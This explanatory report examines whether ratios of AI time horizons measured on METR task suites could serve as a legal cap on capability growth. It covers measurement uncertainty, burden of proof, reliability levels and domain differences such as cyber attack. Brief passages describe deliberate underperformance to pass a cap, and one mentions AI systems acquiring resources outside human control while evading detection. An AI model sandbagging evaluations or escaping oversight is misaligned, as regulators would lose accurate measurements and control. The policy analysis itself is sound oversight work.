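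The same goes for the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The rule would also have to specify how evaluators turn human attempts into task lengths. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If two models were at opposite ends of that range, the ratio of their horizons would change by about 15%. A frozen suite also becomes too easy as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even TH1.1 as nearly saturated.

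Evaluators who renew the suite have to run old models on the new tasks, and this would come up often. METR published TH1 in March 2025 and TH1.1 in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues reported on TH2 that November, so each suite lasted about ten months. If a rule compared every new model with the best one from seven months earlier, the reference model would predate the suite for the suite's first seven months. Rescoring one reference model takes a manageable one to two weeks of work, much less than building new tasks. A conversion factor could not replace rescoring, because METR's horizons for the same models changed by anything from −57% to +55%.

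The old model must still be available, though. METR rescored only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Some of the others were no longer public, some had been too weak at release to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR tested the original GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but only in the old software. A law could require developers to keep reference models running for evaluators. With a two-year comparison period, that could mean maintaining models long after customers had stopped using them.

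Rescoring can also overturn earlier decisions. By the time TH1.1 put GPT-5 at more than twice the horizon of Claude Opus 4, people had been using GPT-5 for five months. The law would probably have to treat the decision at release as final, even if a better suite later gave a different result.

Developers could train on any tasks they can see, whether the suite is frozen or renewed. Under a ratio cap, a developer would want the new model to look worse and the reference model to look better, and access to the tasks would help with both. With most benchmarks, the worry is instead that training on the tasks makes a new model look better than it is. METR has made only 34 of its 228 tasks public, including all five that remain from RE-Bench.

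In March, METR recalculated its horizons without the public tasks. Most changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about five hours, the ratio between them would fall from 2.4 to about 1.4, well below a cap of 2. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one task that Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the result only shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. An evaluator using private tasks would have less need to rely on a developer's assurances.

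Secrecy makes testing harder, because METR has to find a provider that will not retain the data when it runs its private tasks on open-source models. It also prevents developers from checking the test that determines whether they can release a model. They would have reason to object, given how many faults METR found in TH1. Evaluators could publish each suite after retiring it so that outsiders could check past verdicts, but each new suite would then need entirely new tasks. METR reused most of TH1, and its January note describes both building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive".

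## GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5: how uncertain one ratio is

Even if a law settled on one task suite, the ratio of two horizons would be an estimate, because any suite is a sample of possible tasks. On TH1.1, METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320, a ratio of 1.5. The 95% confidence intervals, 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, are much wider than the gap between the models. The true ratio may exceed a cap of 2 even though the measured ratio is well below it.

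### An interval for the ratio

Combining the extremes of the two models' estimates gives too wide a range for the ratio, from 0.35 (170 divided by 480) to 6.2 (729 divided by 117). Either end would be correct only if METR had underestimated one model and overestimated the other, both as badly as possible.

Logarithms give a better answer, since they turn the ratio into a difference. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors if the errors follow a normal distribution, so each model's standard error s is the width of its interval in logarithms divided by 3.92:

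GPT-5: (ln 480 − ln 117) / 3.92 = 0.36

Claude Opus 4.5: (ln 729 − ln 170) / 3.92 = 0.37

The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then:

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ · s₁ · s₂)

ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two models' time horizon estimates. If ρ is 0, overestimating one model's time horizon doesn't make overestimating the other's more likely. If ρ is close to 1, the two estimates are nearly always too high or too low together, and most of the error cancels in their ratio. ρ cannot be calculated from METR's published intervals, so every correlation in this table is an assumption.

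| Assumed correlation | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 to 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.95 to 2.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

If the errors are independent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be between half and four times as long as GPT-5's. At a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the ratio is much narrower but still includes both 1 and 2, so we could not tell whether the horizon grew at all or whether it more than doubled. The interval excludes 2 only if the correlation exceeds about 0.92. These figures are approximate, partly because the formula assumes that METR's intervals are symmetric on a log scale, when they actually extend further upward than downward.

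### Why the two models' errors are related

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary with a different sample. The bootstrap has three levels because the tasks come in families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and each model attempts each task several times. It first draws families at random with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each chosen family and runs from each chosen task in the same way, fits the curve again, and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling all the runs as if they were unrelated would have made the interval too narrow, because eight runs of one task provide much less information than single runs of eight different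 tasks.

Some of these draws contain unusually easy tasks for their length, which raises every model's measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the errors as "highly correlated between models" and trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In the original data, the average correlation between models' results across tasks was about 0.73. That supports the idea of shared errors, but the ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors in the fitted horizons, so 0.73 can't be used as its value.

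The strongest statistical argument for capping a ratio instead of setting an absolute limit is that the ratio can be less uncertain than a single model's horizon. Suppose a law set a limit of five hours. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is uncertain by a factor of about 2.1 in either direction, so nobody could say with much confidence which side of the limit it was on. If the errors in the two models' horizon estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.6. But if the correlation is below about 0.5, the ratio is less certain than Claude Opus 4.5's horizon alone, because dividing by GPT-5's horizon adds more error than it removes.

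According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the bootstrap runs separately for each model, so the published intervals contain no information about the correlation. An evaluator could avoid guessing the correlation by resampling the tasks many times, fitting both models' curves to each sample, and recording the ratio of their time horizons. The middle 95% of those ratios would be the interval. A ratio cap should require this calculation, which would take little extra work because METR publishes its run data and analysis code.

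Extra runs of the same tasks would narrow the interval only slightly. GPT-5 gets the same result every time on most tasks near its horizon, so its score depends heavily on which tasks the suite contains. Adding tasks helps much more. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1, which has twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. The interval can widen again for stronger models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

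### Tasks that favour one model

Errors cancel only if the tasks affect both models in the same way. METR's public tasks include six that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always complete, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on five of them. Four of the five come from RE-Bench:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model as a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get an older model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
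| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |
| Work out a hidden formula (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |

The goal of every RE-Bench task is to get the best possible result on some measure, and METR notes that Claude Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at such work. Although this ability is real, adding more of these tasks to the suite would raise Claude Opus 4.6's horizon much more than its predecessor's, and removing them would lower it much more, as happened when METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks.

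A bootstrap that uses the same draws for both models would capture part of this problem. Some draws would contain several RE-Bench tasks and others none, so the ratio would vary and the interval would widen. But if METR's tasks in general favor one developer's style of training, or the scaffold suits only one of the models, every resample will have the same bias and the interval won't reflect it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from different companies, so their strengths probably differ more than those of two successive models from the same company, and their errors may be less closely related.

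### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the human times, because the bootstrap varies the tasks and runs but treats each task's length as exact. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts per task would reduce the factor for human attempts to about 1.6, but METR has no timed attempts for most of the longest tasks.

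In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in November 2026, random errors in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's could then be as low as 93 minutes or as high as 492, and Claude Opus 4.5's as low as 139 or as high as 736. Both would shift by the same factor, so their ratio would still be 1.5.

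Whether an error cancels depends on whether it affects short and long tasks equally. Suppose that a task with a recorded length of t should really have a length of c · t^a. Fitting the curve to the corrected lengths changes each horizon from h to c · h^a, so the ratio becomes:

(h_new / h_old)^a

The constant c cancels out of the ratio, but the exponent a remains. If a is 1, every length is wrong by the same factor and the ratio is unaffected. If a is 1.2, long tasks differ from short ones by more than they do in the recorded times, and the ratio between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 1.5 to 1.6. It would reach 2 if a were about 1.7.

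An error of this kind can be large. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. For issues estimated at under 15 minutes, the researchers used a length of 3.9 minutes, but contractors took an average of 33 minutes on a sample of four. For issues estimated at one to four hours, the researchers used 120 minutes, and contractors took an average of 132 minutes on a sample of two. The lengths based on annotators' estimates differ by a factor of 31 between the two groups, while the contractors' times differ by a factor of only four.

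o1's horizon was 62 times as long as that of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, on SWE-bench Verified, but six times as long on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' low time estimates for easy issues reduced the weaker models' horizons. The tasks also differ, so the estimates may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who relied on them could have reported a step ten times too large.

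The ratio may also depend on whether the task times come from contractors or maintainers. Contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers on METR's own code, and only a constant slowdown would cancel out of the ratio. The slowdown was greater on the shorter repairs. Three that each took a maintainer 5 minutes took contractors 69 to 93 minutes, while one that took a maintainer 20 minutes took a contractor 113, and that fix still needed changes. Four repairs are very little evidence, but if the pattern is general, ratios based on maintainers' times would be higher than METR's.

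Counting failed human attempts would mostly affect both models' horizons alike. METR leaves these attempts out when it calculates task lengths, partly because many people seemed to fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI model. Some lacked the expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged contractors to leave tasks early for ones where they could earn more. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the human attempts, people had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. If counting the failures raised one model's horizon by 28% and the other's by 47%, the two ends of ErnestScribbler's range, the ratio between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would still be between 1.3 and 1.7.

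Errors in the lengths of the longest tasks cancel less in the ratio because they mainly affect the stronger model, and their direction is unclear. METR's March note argues that many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than their ratings, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 36%. As a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost 15% and GPT-5 lost nothing, the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

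Kwa and colleagues suspect the opposite, because only successful attempts count. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, though this can't be tested with the public data. If it did, the harder tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and the ratio between a strong model and a weaker one would be too low.

None of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even a 10% error in METR's 131-day figure would only move the matching six-month ratio from 2.6 to somewhere between 2.4 and 2.9. A judgment about one new model is less certain, because errors average out over the many models in a trend but not in a single ratio.

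### Who bears the doubt

A limit of 2 doesn't by itself settle what happens when the 95% interval includes 2. The law could put the burden of proof on the regulator, who could block a model only if the whole interval were above 2, or on the developer, who could release a model only if the whole interval were below 2. It could also ignore the interval and use the measured ratio.

At the assumed correlation of 0.8, the ends of the interval are a factor of 1.57 above and below the measured ratio. A regulator that had to prove a violation could therefore block a model only if its measured ratio exceeded 2 × 1.57, or about 3.15. A developer that had to prove compliance would need a measured ratio below 2 / 1.57, or about 1.27. Claude Opus 4.5, with a measured ratio of 1.5, could go ahead if the regulator had the burden of proof, but not if Anthropic did.

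The chance of a wrong decision depends on the true ratio, which nobody knows. This table shows how often each version of the rule would block a model if errors were as large as for this pair and normally distributed on a log scale.

| True ratio | Regulator must prove a breach | Measured ratio decides | Developer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 1.25 | under 0.1% | 2% | 47% |
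| 1.5 | 0.1% | 11% | 76% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 2.5 | 16% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 42% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 85% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the regulator has the burden of proof, almost no developer will lose a lawful release, but a model with three times the horizon of its predecessor will get through 58% of the time. If the developer has the burden, such a model will almost never get through, but 76% of models whose true ratio is 1.5 will also be blocked. Using the measured ratio alone balances the two kinds of error more evenly, although it still blocks a model with a true ratio of 1.5 about one time in nine.

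The burden of proof can matter more than the choice of k. Suppose that developers take a step every six months and aim for the highest measured ratio that would pass. A nominal cap of 2 would then allow horizons to grow about tenfold in a year if the regulator had to prove a violation, but only about 60% if developers had to prove compliance. If the correlation were only 0.6, the highest passing ratios would be 3.8 with the burden on the regulator and 1.05 with the burden on developers, who could then show almost no progress.

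Which mistake is worse depends on what the cap is for. A wrongly blocked model can be released later, when there is better evidence, but a release is hard to reverse once people have built products on the model or downloaded its weights. That favours putting the burden of proof on developers when the model could be dangerous. For a small step between two weak models, the same rule would cause delays with little benefit.

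The burden of proof also affects who wants better measurements. A developer who must prove compliance benefits from a narrower interval and so has a reason to pay for more tasks. If the regulator must prove a breach, the developer benefits from noise. Statistical error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of independent tasks, so reducing the factor of 1.57 to 1.25 would take about four times as many tasks as TH1.1 has. With that many tasks, a measured ratio of 1.5 would pass under all three versions of the rule.

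Developers who bear the burden might also ask for new tests until they pass. A model with a true ratio of 1.5 has a 24% chance of passing one test, but a 55% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. Repeating the same tasks would help a developer much less, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks. The rule would have to limit the number of retests on new tasks or combine all the results.

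A longer comparison period would reduce the effect of noise. A cap of 2 every six months corresponds to a cap of 16 over two years. If the measurement error stayed the same, the two limits would be about 10 and 25, equivalent to yearly growth of 3.2-fold and 5-fold, which are much closer together than 60% and tenfold. The error would probably be somewhat larger, since different tasks determine the horizons of models two years apart. A two-year cap on its own would also still allow a sudden jump.

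The law could also create a middle category for models with measured ratios between 1.27 and 3.15, which developers could release only to a limited group while evaluators test them on more tasks. Nine of the sixteen record-setting models from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen in this category, based on their ratios to the best model of seven months earlier on METR's original suite. The other seven had higher ratios.

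## o3 and GPT-5: the ratio at two levels of reliability

The success rate specified in the rule can also decide whether a model passes. The comparisons so far have used 50% horizons, but METR also publishes 80% horizons, and the ratio between the same two models can differ considerably between the two levels. In August 2025, METR gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5 one of 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 1.5. According to tdko, who posted METR's results on the forum LessWrong, the 80% horizons were 20 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 1.25. A cap of 1.4 would have blocked GPT-5 at 50% and allowed it at 80%. That cap is close to the historical trend, in which horizons double every 207 days and so would grow by a factor of 1.46 in the 113 days between the two releases.

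METR concluded in its GPT-5 evaluation that further "incremental development" was unlikely to pose certain severe risks. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explains that this meant improvements no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes in design or in what the model could access. METR didn't express this limit as a number. As a horizon ratio, it would be 1.5 at 50% success but only 1.25 at 80%, or 1.3 at 80% using the 26 minutes that the report gives for GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was about 1.2 times GPT-5's at both levels, so it was within the limit whichever level was used. METR now prefers to define future steps by calendar time or computing power, because it considers a definition based on the resulting capabilities circular.

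### Where the difference comes from

On METR's fitted curve, the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Dividing the new model's 80% horizon by the old one's gives:

ratio at 80% = (h_new / h_old) · 4^(1/β_old − 1/β_new)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio is the same at 50% and 80%. If the new model has a flatter curve (a smaller β), the exponent is negative and the ratio is lower at 80%.

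The slopes follow from the published horizons, since β = ln 4 / ln(h / h₈₀). The 80% horizon is 4.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon for o3 and 5.5 times shorter for GPT-5, so β is about 0.91 for o3 and 0.81 for GPT-5. The exponent is about −0.13, so the ratio at 80% success is 1.49 · 4^(−0.13), or about 1.25. Replacing the 4 with the odds p/(1 − p) gives the ratio at any other success rate p.

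| Success rate | o3 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.1 hours | 12.5 hours | 1.77 |
| 50% | 92 minutes | 137 minutes | 1.49 |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.25 |
| 90% | 8.2 minutes | 9.2 minutes | 1.13 |
| 99% | 35 seconds | 29 seconds | 0.83 |

At success rates above about 96%, the curves give GPT-5 a shorter time horizon than o3. GPT-5 was probably not worse at half-minute tasks, but a curve with only two parameters can mislead. METR warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon, because the curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately.

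The invented model with five tasks and a 62-minute horizon shows how this happens. Suppose its successor gets the same results on the four shorter tasks but completes the eight-hour task four times out of eight instead of once. The best fit then gives h ≈ 209 minutes and β ≈ 0.58. The 50% horizon grows 3.4-fold, but the 80% horizon grows only from about 16 minutes to 19. The 90% horizon falls from about 8 minutes to 5, although the successor did no worse on any task. A cap of 2 would therefore block the successor if it applied to the 50% horizon but allow it if it applied to the 80% horizon.

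The difference in slope between o3 and GPT-5 may also be partly noise. The slopes would have matched if GPT-5's 80% horizon had been 30 minutes instead of 25, which is within METR's 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes. That interval spans a factor of eight, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5's 50% horizon.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

On one simple theory of why AI models fail, the ratio would be the same at every success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

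p = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, o3 would succeed at half of 92-minute tasks, a quarter of 184-minute tasks and an eighth of 276-minute tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's rationale is that a long task is made up of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This would also explain why a model that can do a day's work can't reliably do a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days'.

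The horizon at success rate p is h · ln p / ln 0.5. The factor after h depends only on p, so it cancels in the ratio of two models' horizons. If o3 and GPT-5 both followed this rule exactly, the ratio of their horizons would be 1.5 at every success rate, including 80% and 99%.

The rule also predicts the ratio between the two published horizons. Because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32, an 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. That would be 30 minutes for o3 and 44 for GPT-5, well above the measured 20 and 25. Ord compared the prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, and considered that close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models. Chance could explain one model missing the predicted factor of three, but it is less likely to explain nearly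 all of them missing it in the same direction.

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea on METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, κ, lets the chance of failure change as the task goes on. The chance is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. κ was below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Those values imply 80% horizons between 3.5 and 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which fits METR's measurements better than a constant hazard does. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant-hazard model.

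A falling hazard may reflect differences between tasks rather than a model becoming more dependable the further it gets. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging them produces a curve that looks like a falling hazard, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Early failures come mostly from the hard tasks, and the long tasks that models still complete are disproportionately easy.

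A ratio cap doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. The ratio is the same at every success rate whenever the new model's curve is the old one stretched to longer tasks without changing shape. That would happen if every model had the same κ, or the same β on METR's curve. The ratio differs between success rates when a model improves more on some task lengths than on others, as the invented successor did.

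### Similar trends, different steps

The shape of the curve has changed little across many models. In the 2019–2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. A drafter would therefore get nearly the same k from either trend. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists this match among the puzzles in METR's paper and calls it "interesting, maybe surprising". Ord's original model predicts the match, because halving the hazard doubles every horizon. The Weibull results suggest a similar explanation. According to Ord, newer models have a lower overall hazard, but κ has stayed around 0.6.

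The average trend doesn't help much in judging a particular release. This table uses METR's published time horizons to compare the ratios at the two levels of reliability for several pairs of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a Google model.

| Older and newer model | Task suite | Ratio at 50% | Ratio at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
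| o3 and GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | TH1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | TH1.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

On TH1, a cap of 2 would have blocked Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% reliability but not at 80%, where its horizon was 27 minutes, the same as GPT-5's. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ, closer to the 0.37 that Hamilton found for people, because that would explain why its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. But Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models, which left Ord "pretty puzzled" and inclined to blame noise in the data.

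Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out shortly after Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon half as long but a longer 80% horizon. The choice of reliability level therefore affects which of these models ranks as more capable, as well as the size of the step.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for many uses. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, for example when mistakes do serious damage and are hard to detect. A drafter worried about AI models taking over such work might prefer to cap the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one.

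Measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks, because current models complete only those 99% of the time. METR says that such tasks are harder to design and to time people on reliably. METR's January note estimates that the measurement would also take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than TH1.1 has altogether. A less varied suite could easily miss the kinds of task that models fail in practice.

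Broken tasks would also be a serious problem at 99% reliability. If 2% of the tasks were impossible or wrongly scored, even a perfect model would score 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero, and the ratio between two models would be zero divided by zero. The same faults would barely affect the ratio of 50% horizons.

An evaluator could instead extend the fitted curve up to 99%, but the resulting horizon depends heavily on the type of curve. In Hamilton's analysis, the Weibull curve fitted seven AI models better and the logistic curve fitted seven others better. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80%, but at 99%, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The next table shows three curves extended from the August 2025 figures. The logistic and Weibull curves pass through each model's 50% and 80% horizons, and the constant-hazard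 curve passes through only the 50% horizon.

| Type of curve | o3's 99% horizon | GPT-5's 99% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 80 seconds | 119 seconds | 1.49 |
| Logistic | 35 seconds | 29 seconds | 0.83 |
| Weibull | 18 seconds | 14 seconds | 0.77 |

GPT-5 would exceed a cap of 1.4 under the constant-hazard curve but not under the Weibull or logistic curves, which both give it a shorter time horizon than o3. Hamilton thinks that telling those two curves apart on very easy tasks could take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks or more.

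METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so close. That is a reasonable guess about the long run, but it wouldn't help an evaluator decide whether one new model had exceeded a cap at 99% reliability.

### What 50% means for a single task

A 50% horizon could mean that a model has an even chance of solving every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. GPT-5 was somewhere in between. It always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, sometimes solved about a third, and never solved the rest.

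This matters most when someone can try again. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance at every task, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Suppose instead that it always solves some tasks, never solves others, and has a 50% chance on the rest. A single attempt at a random task would still succeed half the time, but five attempts would raise this only to 66%, and no number of attempts could raise it above two thirds. A person who wants one particular harmful task done may therefore gain less from repeated attempts than the 50% figure suggests, though the model may also already do that task every time.

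A model that "always" solves a task in testing may also fail it in later use. METR now runs each task six times, and a model with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all six about half the time. Someone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get it by picking the tasks that a model solved in every run.

Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, an 80% horizon can be defined either for a task of typical difficulty or for a randomly chosen task, which might be exceptionally hard. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimated that the two horizons differ by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones, compared with METR's 15 minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition,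 because the curve fit already includes hard and easy tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR used the random-task definition in a separate model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

The disagreement is mostly about absolute horizons, and much of it would cancel in a ratio. The reanalysis follows the usual practice in educational testing, which gives each test question its own slope rather than each test taker. When each task has its own slope, all AI models share the same curve, shifted to longer or shorter tasks, so the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every success rate. METR instead gives each AI model its own slope, which Kwa and colleagues chose partly because they had far fewer models than tasks. An evaluator who used the educational testing approach would report one ratio for o3 and GPT-5 instead of both 1.5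 and 1.25, but that ratio would not show any real difference in how reliable the two models are.

### Choosing a level for the cap

If a single success can do serious harm, the law should use a low success rate. An attacker trying to break into a network may be able to fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so a model's 10% or 20% horizon is more relevant than its 80% horizon. But GPT-5's 20% horizon would be about 12.5 hours, which is hard to measure because TH1 had very few tasks that long. Horizons at high success rates are also hard to measure, because there are too few reliable short tasks.

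Other dangers depend on consistent work over many steps. METR's November 2025 report considers two of them: AI making AI researchers more than ten times as productive, and AI systems acquiring and defending the resources to operate outside human control. A tenfold speedup would leave people almost no time to check the work, since reviewing and correcting code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. An AI system operating on its own would have to avoid detection by police and fraud investigators, and one mistake could expose it. METR considered both unlikely within six months, partly because it expected models to keep failing day-long tasks more than 20% of the time.

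The 80% horizon is too strict for harm that takes only one success and too lenient for work that people no longer check. It is also noisier than the 50% horizon, and a developer could deliberately lower it by having the new model fail a few easy tasks. The 50% horizon is the best measured of any horizon, so it is the more sensible basis for a cap.

But a cap at 50% alone would miss a model that became much more reliable without being able to do longer tasks. If a successor kept GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes but had a very steep curve, its 80% horizon could also approach 137 minutes. That would be more than five times GPT-5's 80% horizon, while the ratio at 50% would be exactly 1. A second, looser cap on the 80% horizon could guard against this. For example, limits of 2 at 50% and 3 at 80% would block such a successor, and the extra noise at 80% would rarely cause an ordinary release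 to be blocked.

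## Horizons in mathematics, computer use, cyber attack and other domains

Almost all the horizons so far measure work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. None of Kwa and colleagues' tasks requires a mouse or cooperation with another person. The same model can have a far longer or shorter horizon at other kinds of work. For a ratio cap, these differences in length matter less than whether horizons grow at the same rate in each kind of work.

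### One model, many horizons

METR's 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to other benchmarks, covering computer use, mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, autonomous driving and simulated robotics, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons in computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In its January note, METR attributes this gap to problems such as poor perception. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of one to three minutes at using a computer by sight.

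On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people completed about 73% of the tasks and took a median of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40% when *Where's my ten minute AGI?* compared them in 2025. Physical work can be even harder for AI. METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, although its software horizon was roughly two hours.

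These gaps cancel out of the ratio if they stay the same from one model to the next. METR found similar exponential trends across domains even though the horizons differ, which suggests the ratios may often be similar too.

Suppose a new model had the same software horizon as its predecessor but could process screen images well enough for its computer-use horizon to match its software horizon. Its ratio to its predecessor would be 1 for software and between 40 and 100 for computer use. Fixing one weakness could thus produce a larger ratio than years of ordinary progress, and whether the model met the cap would depend on which domain the rule named.

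### Cyber attack

Several groups have measured horizons for cyber attack, where the danger is more obvious. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The task lengths were experts' estimates, and Peters called the work a rough research note.

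Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts. It found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, or thirty times Peters's six minutes. Even a full year of growth at the faster Lyptus rate would multiply the horizon by only 4.3, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the studies, such as the tasks and how long the models could work on them.

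The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of cyber tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. It timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

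AISI gives each model at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. This keeps results comparable over time, but it probably lowers the ratio between new and old models, because recent models benefit more from a larger budget. Raising the limit would not give a better ratio, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more.

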